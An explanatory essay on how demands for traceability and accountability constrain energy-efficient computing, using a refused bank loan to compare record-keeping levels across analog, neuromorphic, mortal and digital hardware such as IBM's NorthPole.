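# Traceable or efficient computing: how demands for accountability limit less predictable machines

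## What do predictable, traceable and accountable mean for a computer?

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards how a system reached a result, to a stated level of detail. Ordinary digital computers provide much of this with little extra effort, because they follow exact instructions and can repeat them. Several newer ways of computing use less energy or time because they give up some of that exactness. Analog chips calculate with physical quantities such as voltages, which drift and carry noise. The servers that run large language models (programs that have learned to write text from huge amounts of it) often give slightly different answers to the same question. Some experimental models work through a problem in internal numbers instead of writing out the steps in words. All of these methods make it harder to establish later what happened and who should be held accountable.

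People use the words "predictable", "traceable" and "accountable" loosely, so an example helps to clarify them. Suppose, as an ordinary case, that a bank refuses a woman a loan of 20,000 euros without any employee looking at her application. She entered her income, debts, job and address into a web form, and a model trained on past loans gave her a score of 0.58. The bank's threshold was 0.60, so it sent her a refusal letter within a minute. When she complains a month later, how much of the decision the bank can reconstruct depends on which records it kept.

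### Five levels of record

| Level of record | What the bank has kept | What someone can settle with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Her form, her score, the letter | Whether the bank had her figures right, and how it treated people with similar ones |
| Event log | Time-stamped entries for selected events: which model version ran, when it fetched a credit report, whether an employee stepped in | The order of events and the components involved |
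| Enough to replay | The model, the code, the settings and any random numbers, so that the computation can run again | Whether the score really came from that model, and what she would have scored with a higher income |
| Intermediate states | The numbers the model produced on the way from form to score | Where in the calculation her application parted from one that succeeded |
| Reasons a person can follow | An account such as "debts too high for this income", provided it matches what determined the score | Whether the ground was a fair one, and what she could change |

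Even the inputs can omit relevant facts, because a program can take in only the kinds of data it has a place for. A post on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, *responsibility and automated decision making draft* (2023), pointed this out in a discussion of loan decisions. If an applicant was about to inherit a house and the form had no box for that, even the most detailed record of the computation would not contain the fact.

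The levels also don't build neatly on one another. A bank that can replay a run exactly doesn't need to store the intermediate states, because it can produce them again on request. This does much to keep the records of ordinary software small, but it fails as soon as the second run can differ from the first. The bank then has to capture any intermediate states it wants while the machine is working. Getting from those states to reasons is a different kind of problem, which storing more numbers doesn't solve.

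In practice, organisations seem content with fairly limited records. *Accountability Capture* (2025) surveyed people about how their organisations keep records on algorithmic systems. Respondents said their systems automatically recorded things such as customer information, usage logs, performance measures and operational or financial details. Only 15% agreed that their organisation was failing to record something it should record or would like to. This is the record-keepers' own view, and refused applicants might disagree.

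### Properties that come apart

Predictability is how well someone can say in advance what a system will output, or how long it will take. Determinism is the property that the same input and starting state always give the same result; engineers call it bitwise when every bit agrees. A deterministic program can still be hard to predict. One example is a program that takes a number x between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4x(1 − x), and repeats. If it starts from 0.2, it will print the same sequence every time. But an error in the starting value roughly doubles at each step, on average, so someone who knows that value only to within a ten-millionth cannot predict the sequence after about 25 steps. Mathematicians call this behaviour chaotic, and weather simulations show it on a much larger scale.

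The same toy example shows how easily bitwise determinism is lost. The rules 4x − 4x² and 4x(1 − x) are mathematically identical, but a computer that keeps about sixteen digits rounds them at different points. After fifty or sixty steps, the two versions give completely different values, although each gives exactly the same values every time it is run. Reproducing a result bit for bit therefore requires the same operations in the same order, not just the same formula.

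Programs that use random numbers can usually be traced, because most of them compute those numbers with a formula. A simple one multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after division by 16. From the starting number 7, which programmers call the seed, it produces 6, 1, 8, 11, and anyone who starts with 7 will get the same sequence. If the bank sends a random tenth of its refusals to a human reviewer and keeps the seed, it can replay the draw years later, even though the applicant could not have predicted it. The bank can then show that this woman's file missed the review by chance and not because somebody pulled it out. A chip that takes its randomness from heat in its own circuits has no seed, so the bank would have to store every draw.

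Explainability is the ability to give a person understandable reasons for a particular output, which a complete trace does not provide. A modest neural network with a million weights (the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned) does about a million multiplications to score one application. Printed fifty to a page, they would fill 20,000 pages. The bank could hand over every page without telling the applicant anything she could use. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study with practitioners, similarly distinguishes being able to reconstruct a decision from anyone still understanding the system as a whole. One participant feared a "loss of architectural visibility" as machine-written code accumulates. The study then combines the two into a single dimension, on the grounds that they rest on the same organisational competence. That may suit a firm assessing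 itself, but a bank with the 20,000 pages would do very well on reconstruction and very badly on understanding.

Auditability means that an outsider can check a system's behaviour against a rule, using records or tests. A system can be auditable with hardly any trace. An auditor who suspects that the model penalises certain postcodes can submit a thousand pairs of made-up applications that differ only in postcode and compare the scores. This test needs only inputs and outputs, but those would not be enough to tell this particular woman whether her postcode brought her own score below 0.60. A bank that keeps a perfect trace but doesn't let outsiders see it is less auditable than one that keeps almost no records but allows the test.

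Traceability has more than one established meaning. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) collects several from technical standards. The standards body ISO and its partners define it as the degree to which someone can establish a relationship between items such as a requirement and the component that meets it. One design principle from NIST, the US standards agency, is that it should be possible to trace a security-relevant action to the party on whose behalf the system took it. Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School, uses a more demanding definition in *Outlining Traceability* (2021). He holds that traceability means establishing how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. Kroll reviewed AI principles and policy documents from around the world, matched their requirements for software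 to existing tools, and found gaps between the two.

For the refused loan, Kroll's version also covers who set the threshold at 0.60, after what discussion, and whether the bank bought the model for personal loans or for credit cards. It includes which past loans the developers trained the model on and who decided that those were a fair guide. None of the five levels covers these facts, because the levels are records of a computation and the facts concern choices people made before it ran. A bank with a perfectly replayable model could therefore fail Kroll's test. More importantly for unconventional machines, a firm can document the purpose, design and training data of a chip that never does the same thing twice. Changing the hardware affects only the part of traceability that concerns how a given run arrived at a given result.

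### Why a record does not make anyone answer

Accountability means that someone must answer for what a system did and can face consequences for it. In *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, Lechterman (2021) complains that no two commentators seem to use the term in the same way. Some mean more or less that a system is morally justifiable, while others mean only that aspects of its performance are traceable. The narrower use is misleading because it makes the problem of accountability look solved once the logging works.

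Many writers on algorithms have borrowed the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability as a relation between an actor, who must explain and justify what happened, and a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose sanctions. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) read this as leaving four questions open: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. In the loan example, the actor might be the bank, the firm that sold it the model, or the manager who approved the purchase. The fault might be one wrong refusal or a pattern of them, and the forum might be the applicant, a regulator or a newspaper. A log of the computation doesn't settle any of these questions. In Lechterman's terms, accountability requires the parties to agree on who owes whom an account and by what standard, and it requires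 the one who owes the account to be able to give it; better records help only with the second requirement.

Logs do not always help much with that, because they mostly serve the people who build and debug a system. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), on AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, found many logs that were complete enough for debugging but lacked information an institution would need. A tool history may show that a program sent a message but not which request authorised the recipient, which policy allowed it, or who can take the message back. The bank's log has the same weakness if it records the minute the refusal letter went out but not who approved sending such letters without review. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) proposes that programs of this kind also record the relevant state of the world at each decision point, the options considered, the one chosen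 and why, and the results. It concedes that the two sides may disagree about what is relevant. Somebody also has to judge whether the recorded justification is a good one.

Recording everything is a poor remedy because much of the record would be about people. In the *Accountability Capture* survey, the systems affected employees in 88% of responses and customers in 48%. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that private data can end up with developers and auditors who don't need it. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) argues for records that cover both the human and technical parts of the whole process but stay in proportion to the transparency each case requires. On that view, a film recommendation needs a less detailed record than a loan decision, so a machine too noisy for loan decisions could be acceptable for recommending films.

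In 1996, when most programs still followed rules that people had written by hand, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum named four barriers to holding anyone accountable when a computer system does harm: many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later re-examined these barriers for machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data.

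The problem of many hands is that so many people contribute to a system that no one person appears to have caused the harm it does. Machine learning involves even more people. Some define the task, others gather the data, choose the type of model, tune it or monitor it in use, and they often start from a model that another company trained for general purposes. The score of 0.58 may depend partly on a data supplier, a free software library and a consultant who has since left. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing harm back through such borrowed models as "an addressable technical challenge". Better records lower this barrier more than the others.

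Bugs were a barrier to accountability in 1996 because programmers spoke of them as a natural hazard. Learned models make errors easier to excuse. A programmer could have fixed a mistake in a payroll program, whereas a model that is 94% accurate is expected to be wrong 6% of the time. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with that accuracy. Its developers can attribute a missed tumour to the expected errors, and can blame a bug if the error rate rises once doctors start using it.

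Blaming the computer likewise treats a machine as if it could carry guilt. Nissenbaum compared it to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The updated version by Cooper and colleagues is especially relevant to unpredictable machines because it lists non-determinism among the new scapegoats. Developers commonly shuffle the training examples at random, and a different order can yield a model that behaves differently. One study that Cooper and colleagues cite found surprisingly large swings in tumour detection from the order alone. Developers could then blame a missed tumour on bad luck. That defence is weak if the random seed was recorded, since anyone can rerun the shuffle and somebody chose to rely on a single one. Noise from a chip's own physics cannot be rerun, but people can still be to blame for its effects, because those who chose a noisy chip to decide on loans also chose to accept its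 noise.

Ownership without liability is the practice of claiming full property rights in software while disclaiming responsibility for it in the terms of service. Cooper and colleagues write that vendors cite trade secrecy to refuse independent auditors, and that makers of physical systems blame the user, as happened after accidents with Tesla's Autopilot. More detailed records would not remove this barrier, because a vendor may have a flawless replay of the refused loan and a contract that lets it keep the replay to itself.

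Cooper and colleagues argue from examples and do not measure how often each barrier operates, so we cannot tell from their analysis how much harm goes unanswered because there is no record and how much because no one has the power to demand one. They do describe one encouraging case, in which many researchers attributed discriminatory outputs to skewed training data and built methods to correct for it, when they could have blamed bugs or the nature of statistics.

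Accountability is also possible when there are few records. Under strict liability, which Cooper and colleagues favour for harms that many people contributed to, a party pays for the damage even if nobody can show that it did anything wrong. A dog's owner, for example, is liable for a bite even if nobody knows why the dog bit. Legislators could apply the same rule to the bank's model, and the applicant would then have less need of the 20,000 pages. To contest the decision, she would still need the information that Emanuel Moss, one of Cooper's co-authors, lists in *Trust Is Not Enough*: that a system was used, whom to contact and how, and the circumstances of the decision. The two lowest levels of record cover most of this, and almost any machine can support them. Lawmakers often want more, and the European Union's AI Act requires automatic logging in high-risk systems, as *Audit Trails for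 Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

### What efficiency means, and why it presses now

Efficiency depends on how much energy, time or money a useful result takes, for example joules per loan decision or seconds per answer. If the bank may act only on scores it can replay, a score it cannot replay is useless to it, however little electricity it took. Suppose that a conventional chip uses 1 joule per score and a noisier chip uses 0.2. If recording the noisier chip's intermediate states takes another 0.3 joules, it still uses only half as much energy as the conventional chip. If recording them takes 0.9 joules, the total rises to 1.1 and the saving is gone. A requirement to record only inputs and outputs would barely change either chip's energy use.

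Aviation is one of the fields that have long favoured exactness. Misty Davies of NASA explained at a 2023 seminar that aviation expects its hardware and software components to be highly deterministic and deals with most of the remaining uncertainty in day-to-day operation (proceedings published as *Accountable Software Systems*, edited by Könighofer, Kroll and colleagues). Davies added that many people in the field now see this as a barrier to innovation, because software is taking over functions that people used to perform.

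Elsewhere the pressure comes from electricity use. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Their demand grew by 17% that year, and demand from AI-focused centres grew by 50%. The same analysis projected 950 terawatt-hours for 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. By November 2026 the agency's projection for 2030 had risen to roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours, assuming governments carry out their stated policies, according to *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (Euronews, 2026). The agency also estimates that data centres' carbon dioxide emissions will rise by 70% by 2030, according to Kitson (2026) in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*.

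These totals are climbing even though the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. The IEA attributes that fall to better software and hardware, but doesn't separate savings that lose part of the record from those that don't. Its figures therefore show how badly the industry wants efficiency, but not that traceability hinders it. Meanwhile, people keep finding heavier uses, such as reasoning, video generation and multi-step tasks, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer. At 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, a 1 per cent overhead for keeping records would use 10 terawatt-hours. The agency estimates that answering all the world's conventional internet searches with simple AI text queries would take less than 4.

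## Why might efficient computing be harder to predict?

Michael Conrad, a computer scientist at Wayne State University who studied how living things process information, argued from the 1980s onwards that making a machine programmable makes it less efficient. He wanted to build computers out of enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, and *On design principles for a molecular computer* proposed using them for pattern recognition and process control. An enzyme works by changing shape in response to its surroundings, which makes it useful but very hard to program. In *Conformation-Based Computing*, Conrad and Zauner (2003) turned this into a general rule that "programmability, efficiency, and evolutionary adaptability are incompatible". "Incompatible" is a little strong, since they claim that a highly programmable system must give up some efficiency and evolutionary adaptability.

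### Conrad's trade-off

A machine is programmable if a finite set of instructions can prescribe its behaviour exactly. Conrad's 1988 chapter *The Price of Programmability* expresses this as a requirement that the user's manual be finite. The manual can stay short only if each part does the same thing wherever it sits. A NAND gate, a standard building block of digital chips, outputs 0 when both its inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise, and this must hold however many gates the designer adds around it. If neighbouring gates could change its behaviour, the manual would need an entry for every arrangement of neighbours.

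Giving parts fixed behaviour rules out most of the interactions a large machine could use. In a machine with n parts, every part could in principle affect every other, which allows about n² interactions. Parts with fixed behaviour have a fixed number of inputs, C, so the designer can use only C × n of those interactions. The usable share, C/n, shrinks as the machine grows. With a million parts and two inputs each, the share is one in 500,000. If the machine works serially, with only 100 parts active at any moment, it falls to one in ten billion. By comparison, a neuron in a mouse's cortex has about 8,000 inputs on average (Zauner, 2005, *From Prescriptive Programming of Solid-State Devices to Orchestrated Self-organisation of Informed Matter*).

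Neighbouring particles naturally interact, so engineers have to suppress the unused interactions by making each switch out of a great many particles. Zauner writes that a large fraction of a processor's material enforces the rules and processes no information. Conrad and Zauner (1998) give an example from DNA computing, where chemists encode a problem in strands that react by simple rules. The rules hold only if the chemists carefully avoid effects that depend on how the strands fold.

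A machine that did use these interactions would have parts whose behaviour depends on context, so nobody could write a manual for it. Its makers would have to train it, or make random changes and keep the ones that help. Random changes tend to ruin a short program, because it usually controls a much larger table of inputs and outputs, and altering one bit tends to alter many results at once. Proteins survive many mutations because redundant building blocks cushion the effect on their shape. A programmable computer can simulate this tolerance, but according to Conrad's *The brain-machine disanalogy* (1989), the simulation uses too many resources.

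The argument is weak where it moves from interactions that a machine could use to interactions that would help. The n² figure counts every pair of parts as an opportunity, although most pairs might contribute nothing to scoring a loan. Efficiency here also means the number of particles needed for a job, so a machine could use very few particles and still waste electricity. Conrad and Zauner also say that their tabletop prototype, which used proteins to process patterns of signals, did nothing that a formal description couldn't capture.

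### Most functions have no short program

Their other argument relies only on counting. Suppose the bank's loan form had just ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant owns a home, and the model answered only yes or no. Applicants could fill in the form in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways. A lending policy assigns one answer to each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible policies, a number with 309 digits.

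Writing out one policy in full takes 1,024 bits. There are only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of 1,000 bits, and each produces at most one table, so they cover at most one policy in 2²⁴, or about 17 million. (Adding all the shorter programs no more than doubles this.) Almost no policy can therefore be produced by a program 24 or more bits shorter than its table. In general, with n bits of input and m bits of output, programs of b bits can produce at most a fraction 2 to the power of b − m·2ⁿ of all policies. Conrad and Zauner apply this to a machine that sorts black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels by whether they contain some feature. An arbitrary sorting rule could need a program of 10²⁰ gigabytes.

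Nobody can predict a function from examples if it has no short program. If the bank had picked its policy at random from the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible policies, someone who had seen 1,023 of the answers would know nothing about the last one.

It is easy to read too much into this theorem, because nearly all of those policies are absurd and treat almost identical applicants in unrelated ways. A policy that a bank might want, such as approving anyone with seven favourable answers, can be written in one line. Zauner leaves open whether the functions that programmers cannot reach would be useful, but suggests that some might help with ambiguous patterns. He also concedes that giving up programmability does not by itself increase the number of functions a machine can carry out, because the feasible length of training also limits that number. The functions could become more complex, however, since a short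 course of training might pick out a behaviour that has no short description if the physics of the device supplied the rest.

Developers have since found another way around the limits of human programmers on digital computers. A language model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each is in effect a 200-gigabyte program that nobody wrote by hand. Its developers don't prescribe its behaviour line by line, but they can still copy it and, with enough care over the order of operations, replay it. These abilities seem to be fairly good reasons to keep building a network from rigid parts after it has lost its programmability, although Conrad and Zauner held that there were none.

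### Testing the trade-off

Hu and Zeigler (2002), in *The brain-machine disanalogy revisited*, re-examined Conrad's case and concluded that within the classical theory of computation, nobody can confirm that programmability fundamentally limits computing power. They did accept that making a machine programmable uses resources that are then unavailable for solving the problem. For machines and brains that interact with a user in real time, they found more support for some of Conrad's claims, including that symbol-manipulating systems are poor at perceiving the real world. Trained networks on ordinary chips have since become good at perception, so that claim now gives his case less support.

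Miłkowski (2018), in *Morphological Computation*, is sceptical for a different reason. He disputes the idea that using a body's physical form to compute is a special kind of computing. He argues that a machine's material affects its noise, wear, speed and energy use, but that gears and pulleys can compute the same range of functions as electric signals. On this view, Conrad's trade-off could still hold for the physical properties that matter for efficiency, but it would have no bearing on what machines can compute in principle.

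Gunji and Uragami (2020) tested a loosely related trade-off in *Breaking of the Trade-Off Principle between Computational Universality and Efficiency*. They used the 256 elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and change according to a fixed rule based on their own value and those of their two neighbours. For each rule, they measured the share of all possible rows it could reach, which they call universality, and the average time it took to reach them. When all the cells updated at the same moment, even the fastest rules took longer as universality increased. When each cell could skip its update with a certain probability, about half the rules beat this limit.

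This result shows that a trade-off can hold for one way of running a machine and fail for another. It doesn't refute Conrad, because the share of reachable rows is only a rough measure of programmability. But the automata exceeded the limit by becoming random, and a physical device that took its randomness from heat would be faster but harder to replay.

### Mortal computation

In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, introduced the idea of mortal computation, in which what a machine has learned works only on the physical device that learned it. In ordinary computers, by contrast, "the knowledge does not die when the hardware dies" (Hinton, quoted in Kleiner, 2024, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*). Ordinary software can outlast its hardware because each type of processor has an instruction set, a list of operations that every copy of the processor carries out in the same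 way. Programs refer only to that list, so they do not depend on the quirks of a particular chip.

A mortal machine has no boundary between software and hardware. Its connections may differ from those of other copies, and its components may respond slightly differently to the same voltage. Training adjusts the weights to suit one particular device, including its flaws, until it gives good answers, so the same weights would be of little use on another device.

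Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, expect this to make hardware cheaper and save a substantial amount of energy. The hardware can be cheaper because the copies no longer have to match. Their argument about energy is mostly about memory. In a conventional computer, moving data between the processor and a separate memory chip takes nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic done on the data. A machine that computes inside its memory avoids most of this movement.

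But that saving doesn't require mortality. A designer can put memory and processing side by side on a chip that works in exact digital steps, and the same programs will run on every copy of the chip. Only the savings from tolerating mismatched, imprecise components tie the knowledge to one device. Ororbia and Friston treat the two kinds of saving together, which makes the conflict between saving energy and copying knowledge look larger than their evidence supports.

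When the knowledge really is tied to one device, it is harder to inspect and repair as well as to copy. If the bank scores its applicants on such a chip and transfers the weights to a second one at another branch, the woman who scored 0.58 on the first chip might score 0.63 on the second and get her loan. The bank could train the second chip to imitate the first, but it could vouch for the match only on the applications it had tried. An engineer who reads out all the weights still lacks the part of the computation that depends on the device's own irregularities, and an auditor would have to test each chip separately. The bank would also have to retrain and retest each chip to repair a fault, whereas a developer can correct ordinary software once and send the correction to every machine. If the first chip burns out before the woman complains, nobody can rerun the computation that led to her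 refusal.

Whether these losses are permanent depends on what mortal computation turns out to be. Kleiner points out that it has no constructive definition yet and that Hinton's text allows two readings. On the first, a mortal computation is an ordinary computation whose details no outside programmer fully knows. Enough measurement could in principle recover those details, though it might take a great deal of effort. On the second, the computation uses hardware properties that no standard program can express, so no amount of measurement would produce an equivalent program. Nobody has shown that a device of the second kind exists.

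### Lower voltage, more errors

The physical trade-off between saving energy and staying reliable is clearest in transistors, the tiny switches that make up digital chips. Each time a transistor switches, the circuit charges or discharges, and the energy this takes grows with the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts the energy to a quarter. But heat makes the electrons in the circuit move randomly, which adds small random voltages that do not shrink when the supply voltage is lowered. The signal is then closer in size to this noise, which sometimes flips a bit.

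The error rate rises much faster than the energy falls. For a rough illustration, suppose that the noise follows a bell curve and that at full voltage it has to reach six standard deviations to flip a bit. (Real chips keep wider margins.)

| Voltage | Energy per switch | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 1 in 1 billion |
| 80% | 64% | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 50% | 25% | 1 in 740 |

A designer could run every operation three times at half voltage and take the majority result. That would use 75% of the original energy, even if the voting used none, and the result would still be wrong about once in 180,000 operations. In this example, repetition uses up most of the energy saved by lowering the voltage and doesn't fully restore reliability.

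Palmer (2020), in *Human Creativity and Consciousness*, argues that many calculations don't need such reliability. Part of the energy cost of a supercomputer goes into making its results reproducible bit for bit. That is essential for bank account numbers, but much less so for the last digits in a simulation of turbulent air, where the equations are approximate anyway. Palmer, a physicist at Oxford, suggests supplying each processor with only as much energy as the accuracy of its task requires, and moving only those bits that carry real information. His model is the brain, which runs on about 20 watts. Many of its nerve fibres are only a tenth of a micron thick, which saves energy but leaves them open to thermal noise, while fibres of a micron or more are dependable and expensive to run. (He also proposes that the noise is a source of human creativity, which he presents as speculation.)

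An error in the eighth decimal place of the loan score of 0.58 would not change the decision, but an error in the first could reverse it. A chip that made errors only in the last digits would be predictable enough for nearly every applicant, although the bank could no longer reproduce its scores bit for bit. Applicants whose scores fell almost exactly on the threshold would need further review.

Computers can also save energy without any randomness by using shorter numbers. A computer that stores its numbers in 8 bits instead of 64 moves far less data and still rounds the same way every time, so its results are less precise but repeatable. Engineers therefore have good reason to try shorter numbers before noisy transistors.

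### A result in favour of analog machines

In *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints*, Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2024) reach nearly the opposite conclusion, for certain problems, from the discussion so far, in which the exact digital machine looked like the traceable one. They start from the demand that everything that determines an algorithm's result should be visible. The machine should then add nothing to the result, so they call an implementation transparent if putting the algorithm on the machine does not change the function it computes.

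Digital machines can fail this test because they cannot hold most real numbers exactly. They represent each such number by a series of fractions that gets closer and closer to it, and the same number has many such series. For a digital machine, transparency requires the result to be the same whichever series represents the number. Boche and colleagues prove that a transparent digital implementation of a function exists exactly when a program can compute the function to any desired accuracy from such approximations.

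Suppose an applicant's true score is exactly the bank's threshold of 0.60, and the computer receives it as 0.59, 0.599, 0.5999 and so on. However many terms it reads, it cannot determine whether the score is at the threshold or very slightly below. No program can make this comparison correctly for every real number. In practice banks would first round the score to a fixed number of digits, so the computer would compare the rounded score with the threshold instead of the exact score.

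Boche and colleagues study a harder case, reconstructing medical images from fewer measurements than there are pixels, as in magnetic resonance imaging. Many images fit the same measurements. One standard method, basis pursuit, picks the image with the smallest sum of absolute pixel values among those that fit within a set tolerance. For a range of tolerances, no digital program can solve all problems of this type, or even get arbitrarily close. The proof uses a set of whole numbers for which a program can confirm members but no program can always recognise non-members. It encodes this set in a sequence of imaging problems, so a reliable general solver could also be used to recognise the non-members, which is impossible.

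The analog side of the comparison is the Blum–Shub–Smale machine, a mathematical model from 1989. It stores real numbers with infinitely many digits and adds, multiplies and compares them exactly, each in a single step. On this machine, basis pursuit for real-valued images does have a solution, and so a transparent implementation. But the machine cannot compute square roots, which digital computers can approximate to any desired accuracy, so it cannot carry out a variant of the imaging method that relies on them.

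No engineer knows how to build an analog machine that computes with exact numbers, and Boche and colleagues say that it may be physically impossible because noise prevents exact processing. The machine's whole advantage over a digital one depends on those exact numbers, and if both receive the same approximations, essentially the same limits return. A voltage measured to one part in a million carries about 20 bits, fewer than an ordinary digital number. *Neural Computation Runs on Dissipative Structures Under Cyclic Calibration* (2026) describes how the stability of the material limited the accuracy of past analog computers, which were subject to drift, thermal noise and wear.

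The transparency test does not require records. An ideal analog machine that computed the right function would pass even if it logged nothing. Boche and colleagues call the test a minimum requirement, and they show that a trained neural network built from standard components is computable on both kinds of machine, so the bank can still replay its model digitally. The difficulty is finding a dependable solver for a whole class of problems. *The Shared Prosperity Internet* (2026) suggests that analog designs could surpass digital ones on some measures of trustworthiness, but presents this as a postulate.

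### Theorem, physics and conjecture

The theorems in this debate are the counting argument and the results of Boche and colleagues, and neither involves energy. The effect of voltage on errors is well-established physics, and it conflicts with replay because thermal errors have no seed that could be used to reproduce them. Conrad's trade-off is a plausible physical argument as far as its claim that fixed parts leave most interactions unused. It is still a conjecture that those interactions would do enough useful work to make up for losing the manual, and so is the idea that much more efficient AI will have to be mortal. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, a review from November 2026, still lists among its open questions which kinds of problem analog computers solve with substantially less time and energy than digital ones.

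## What do brain-inspired and analog chips save, and what can no longer be recorded?

Engineers have built machines like those Conrad and Hinton described, and have measured how much energy some of them use. Analog chips calculate inside their own memory, some neuromorphic chips change their stored weights while they work, and networks of tiny wires assemble themselves. Quantum computers differ even more from ordinary ones. Each type of machine loses a different part of the record, but IBM's brain-inspired NorthPole chip loses almost none of it.

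### Analog chips that calculate inside their memory

Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. An analog in-memory chip does this with a grid of wires. A small device at each crossing represents one weight by its conductance (how easily it lets current through). The chip applies the inputs as voltages along the rows. The current through each device is the voltage times the conductance, and the currents that meet in a column add up by themselves. For example, if inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 volts are applied to devices with conductances of 10 and 30 microsiemens in the same column, the currents are 2 and 3 microamperes, and the column carries a total of 5 microamperes.

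An analog grid saves energy because the weights never move and the chip doesn't need thousands of switching operations for each multiplication. Rager and Webster (2023), in *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware*, estimate that energy efficiency and speed could improve by a factor of about 100. In their ideal case, a grid of N × N weights does all N² multiplications in one step, each in its own device, while a common processor needs about N² steps. A real chip also has to turn digits into voltages and column currents back into digits, and the converters use up part of the saving.

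Results vary because no two devices have exactly the same conductance after the chip writes the same weight to them, and every reading contains some noise. In some materials the stored value also drifts. Phase-change memory stores a weight by crystallising part of a glassy material, and its conductance falls roughly as a small power of the time since writing. With an exponent of 0.05, a plausible value, a device keeps 59% of its first-minute conductance after 30 days.

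This matters for the woman who complained a month after the bank refused her loan. If the bank had scored her on such a chip just after writing the weights, it could rerun the score now and multiply every output by 1.7 to correct for the average drift. But a device with a drift exponent of 0.06 would have kept only 53% of its original value, so its weight would still be 10% too low after the correction. Her original score of 0.58 might change enough to cross the threshold.

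The bank would still have a digital copy of the weights it meant to write to the chip. Many of these chips also convert their results to digital form between layers of the network, so the bank could store those intermediate results during the run. It could not recover the noise of a past run, and a rerun would only come close to the original result.

An older kind of analog computer solves equations with connected adders, multipliers and integrators (circuits that accumulate a signal over time). *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* gives the example of a quantity that starts at 1 and shrinks at a rate proportional to its size. One integrator with its output fed back to its input produces a voltage that falls this way. The equivalent digital program advances in steps of 0.01 and reaches 0.3660 after 100 steps, while the exact answer is 0.3679. The program makes the same error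 every time and can save all 100 values. The analog circuit passes through every value in between but stores none of them, and noise slightly changes the final voltage.

Analog computers are fast because they have no instructions to fetch and all their parts work at once. Some single-chip designs solve a system of equations in microseconds. An operator can halt the integrators to read their values, but at that speed the operator has to plan the reading beforehand.

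The review also describes what analog machines still cannot do. As with the imaging problems, any power to compute more than digital machines disappears once results have to withstand small disturbances. The question of speed is still open, and theorists study it by measuring the length of the path that the solution traces instead of the running time, because turning up the integrators shortens any run. The more memory a digital program needs, the more precisely an analog machine must hold its voltages to do the same task. Each further bit halves the permissible error, so noisy circuits are poorly suited to tasks that need a lot of memory. Hybrid machines avoid some of this by leaving storage and exact bookkeeping to a digital computer. The review still lists as unsolved how to design general-purpose analog computers that are accessible to scientists and companies.

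### A brain-inspired chip with a fixed schedule

NorthPole is a digital chip that also keeps its weights close to the circuits that do the arithmetic, with memory beside each of its 256 cores. It works mainly with whole numbers of 8, 4 or 2 bits. *Neural Inference at the Frontier of Energy, Space, and Time* (Akopyan, 2024), IBM's own presentation of the chip, lists "stall-free, deterministic control" among its design principles. IBM's 2023 paper, as quoted in Neural Loop's *NorthPole, IBM's Latest Neuromorphic AI Hardware*, adds that the chip cannot train a network and that its program never branches depending on the data. Software schedules in advance when each core computes and when each number moves.

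NorthPole's fixed schedule helps make it efficient. Ordinary processors often guess which instructions they will need next to avoid long waits for distant memory. NorthPole already has its data in place, which "eliminates the need for speculative, nondeterministic execution", as The Next Platform quotes from the 2023 paper. On a standard image-recognition test, NorthPole processed 25 times as many images per joule as an Nvidia V100, a graphics processor of similar size made with comparable 12-nanometre technology, and five times as many as the newer H100.

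The best-known comparison is *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024). It reports how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a language model with 3 billion weights produced on 16 NorthPole cards and on several graphics processors.

| Processor | Requests at once | Tokens per second per watt | Milliseconds per token for each user |
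|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 0.58 | 2.46 |
| Nvidia H100 | 16 | 4.78 | 4.78 |
| Nvidia L4 | 64 | 19.18 | 46.34 |
| NorthPole | 28 | 42.19 | 0.99 |

The headline advantage of 73 to 1 compares NorthPole with an H100 serving one request at a time, which is the H100's fastest setting but a very wasteful one. With 16 requests, the advantage falls to about 9 to 1. Against the L4, a low-power card, it is 2.2 to 1, although users of the L4 wait 47 times as long for each token. NorthPole also used 4-bit numbers for the values passing through the network, while the graphics processors used 16-bit ones because the researchers knew of no suitable 4-bit software. They attribute the gain mainly to memory bandwidth and secondarily to the shorter numbers. They could not measure the graphics processors' power at each setting, so they assumed the H100 drew 700 watts throughout, which may make it look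 less efficient than it was.

The shorter numbers reduced the model's accuracy only slightly. After some extra training, the model scored 0.292 on a programming test when run on NorthPole and 0.300 when run on a graphics processor.

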